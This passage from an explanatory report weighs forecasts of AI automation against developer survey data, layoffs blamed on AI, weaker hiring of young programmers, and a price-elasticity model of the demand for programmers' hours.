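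Patel also hasn't concluded that today's models can do most jobs. A reader who uses AI at work every day told him that none of this matched their experience. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel replied that he had been arguing for a year and a half that models are less productive because they lack certain learning abilities. He expects automated research to supply those abilities.

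Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives 2040 as his median forecast for full automation. He discusses this with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). They disagree mainly about a feedback loop in which better AI uses a fixed stock of chips and data more effectively to produce even better AI. Kokotajlo thinks it more than 50% likely that such a loop will produce extreme superintelligence within about three years. Erdil puts the probability at 10% to 20% because he thinks there is too little evidence for the loop.

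Erdil expects that by next year the models will be able to beat any video game on Steam and control a robot that folds laundry at roughly human speed. His longer timeline fits a view he and Tamay Besiroglu discussed in a 2025 episode, Metacast's *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, that very smart AI will be one part of a larger change, just as the Industrial Revolution required changes in farming, transport, law and finance as well as more horsepower. If the title gives his forecast at the time, he has since moved it from about 2055 to 2040.

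Patel and Erdil could agree on every test score and still forecast dates a decade apart, because they disagree about what a model's abilities will lead to. Both forecasts cover much more than software, so an agent could take over most programming long before 2040 without contradicting Erdil.

### What developers report

The largest recent survey of programmers is Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), with 30,903 responses from 169 countries. Stack Overflow is a site where programmers answer one another's questions. One question was how much respondents "trust the output from AI tools or AI agents" in their work, and 14,304 people answered it:

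| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| I trust it when I can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
| I trust it for many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16.3% |
| I trust it for low-risk work tasks only | 16.3% |
| I do not trust it for most work tasks | 12.3% |
| I trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure / I do not use AI tools | 0.5% |

Stack Overflow announced that the share of people with some trust in AI had risen from 31% in 2025 to 87% a year later, but the two surveys offered different answer choices. The 87% includes people who trust AI only with low-risk tasks or when they can check the result, so someone who distrusted AI in 2025 could have moved into that group without changing their opinion.

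The share of developers using AI tools rose from 44% in 2023 to 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025, according to Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026). Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) gives the share of coding assistant or agent users who used them every day in 2026 as 73%. They mostly used AI to write code in areas they knew (67%) and to debug (61%). Only 20% used it to deploy, run or troubleshoot live systems.

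*Workplace AI agent use rises, but oversight stays key* (Salivio, 2026) describes a separate Stack Overflow survey of 1,100 developers and other technology workers. Use of agents at work had risen sharply over the previous year, but most organisations still limited what agents could do alone, and 82% of respondents worried about accuracy and security.

Our World in Data warns that the annual survey isn't a random sample, since regular visitors to Stack Overflow are more likely to see it. Programmers who now ask an agent everything may never have come across it. Stack Overflow also sells verified technical knowledge to AI developers, so it benefits from reports that people want answers they can check. Even so, the survey answers are consistent with the logs and the large rewrites, in which people gave agents the most freedom where checking was easy. The answers describe what people will risk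 at work, and someone could refuse to give a brilliant new contractor access to a live database for the same reasons.

### Layoffs that companies blamed on AI

Narayanan and Kapoor examined three well-known rounds of job cuts in 2026. In February the payments company Block cut 4,000 jobs, and its founder, Jack Dorsey, said AI allowed smaller teams. But Block had more than tripled its staff during the pandemic and was under heavy financial pressure. A data scientist who quit afterwards described "very limited gains in productivity" from AI. In April Snap cut about 1,000 jobs, and its chief executive gave AI as the main reason. But an activist investor had just demanded lower costs, and 150 of the jobs were in a single augmented-reality division, whereas cuts due to AI should have fallen on programmers across the company. When Intuit cut about 3,000 jobs in May, the press blamed AI, but the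 chief executive said the cuts had nothing to do with it.

Intuit is the clearest case. The evidence shows that Block and Snap had other reasons to cut jobs, but AI could still have made managers more willing to do so or changed whom they laid off.

Surveys suggest that many companies cut staff because of what they expect AI to do. In a survey of more than 1,000 executives published by *Harvard Business Review*, 21% said their organisations had made large staff cuts in anticipation of AI, and another 39% reported small or moderate ones. Only 2% reported large cuts because of AI already in use. In another survey, 59% of American hiring managers admitted that they emphasise AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because it is better received than citing financial problems.

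Since March 2025, New York has asked employers who file notice of a mass layoff to tick a box if AI was a cause. By late May 2026, only one company, Nespresso, had ticked it. Its layoff affected 46 of the roughly 25,000 people covered by the notices, or 0.2%. Companies fill in the form themselves and may prefer not to tell a regulator what they tell investors. The notices also don't cover jobs that companies never advertised.

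### Slower hiring of young programmers

That gap matters because, in the research that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, AI's effect comes through slower hiring. For that study, Seyed Hosseini and Guy Lichtinger of Harvard used résumés and job advertisements to compare companies that had adopted generative AI with companies that hadn't. Junior employment fell at the adopters relative to the others, while senior employment kept growing. Erik Brynjolfsson and two colleagues at Stanford found in payroll records that employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 fell nearly 20% between late 2022 and July 2025. Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026) reported a fall of the same size alongside a 15% rise in American software job listings, led by senior and AI-related roles.

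Several things besides AI could explain the weak job market for software developers. The US central bank raised interest rates from near zero in early 2022 to more than 5% by mid-2023, which made it expensive to fund growth, and many technology companies had hired too many people before that. A tax change that took effect in 2022 required American companies to spread the deduction for software development over five years, until Congress reversed it for domestic work in 2025. The supply of graduates also grew. Associated Press' *As the coding boom fades, computer science grads focus on AI skills* (2026) puts the jobless rate of recent computing graduates at about 7.1%, higher than for graduates in philosophy or art history, and attributes it partly to the huge number of students who enrolled during the boom.

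These explanations fit the early part of the fall better than AI does, since employment of young developers began to drop in late 2022, when AI coding tools did little more than complete lines of code. Interest rates affected all companies, so they are less able to explain the difference between those that adopted AI and those that didn't. But companies that rush to adopt AI may also be the ones that over-hired, and a company short of money often stops recruiting beginners first. AI is probably part of the cause, but nobody has shown how much it contributed.

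Overall employment of programmers shows no sign of collapse. *The data does not show mass unemployment* (Lemire, 2026) points out that developers made up a larger share of the US population in 2025 than in 2021, and that their average pay had risen slightly, to $148,000. Those figures predate the agents of 2026. The Chinese trade report *美国就业市场整体下滑，但科技行业逆势增岗，软件开发岗最多* (CBINEWS, 2026) cites the industry association CompTIA's analysis of official data for July 2026. Unemployment in technology occupations was 2.8%, compared with 4.3% for all workers, and employers advertised for software developers more than for any other technology role.

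The same report says that the number of people in technology occupations fell by about 26,000 that month. CompTIA takes the low unemployment as a sign that displaced workers soon find new jobs, but some may have taken jobs outside technology or stopped looking. The 2.8% and 7.1% figures can both be correct because official statistics classify unemployed people by their last job, so a graduate who has never had a job doesn't count as an unemployed programmer.

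In *Employment Projections* (2026), the Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that computer and mathematical jobs will increase by 7.3% between 2025 and 2035, about twice the 3.5% for all jobs. This group includes many jobs besides programming, and the ten-year projection may prove wrong, like any forecast.

### Why jobs say little about either question

Suppose agents make each hour of a programmer's work produce s times as much software, and the price of software falls in proportion. If a 1% fall in price makes customers buy about ε% more, the hours of work that companies need change by a factor of

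s^(ε − 1)

With s = 2, companies need 29% fewer hours if ε = 0.5, the same number if ε = 1, and 41% more if ε = 1.5, although the agents are equally good in all three cases. Employment can therefore rise even when agents do half the work, and a much weaker tool could reduce it in a market where customers already have all the software they want.

Employment figures are even weaker evidence about intelligence, since machines that understood nothing, such as automatic telephone exchanges, have put large numbers of people out of work. If the executives in the *Harvard Business Review* survey answered accurately, many people have lost their jobs because of what their employers expect AI to do, whether or not those expectations are right.
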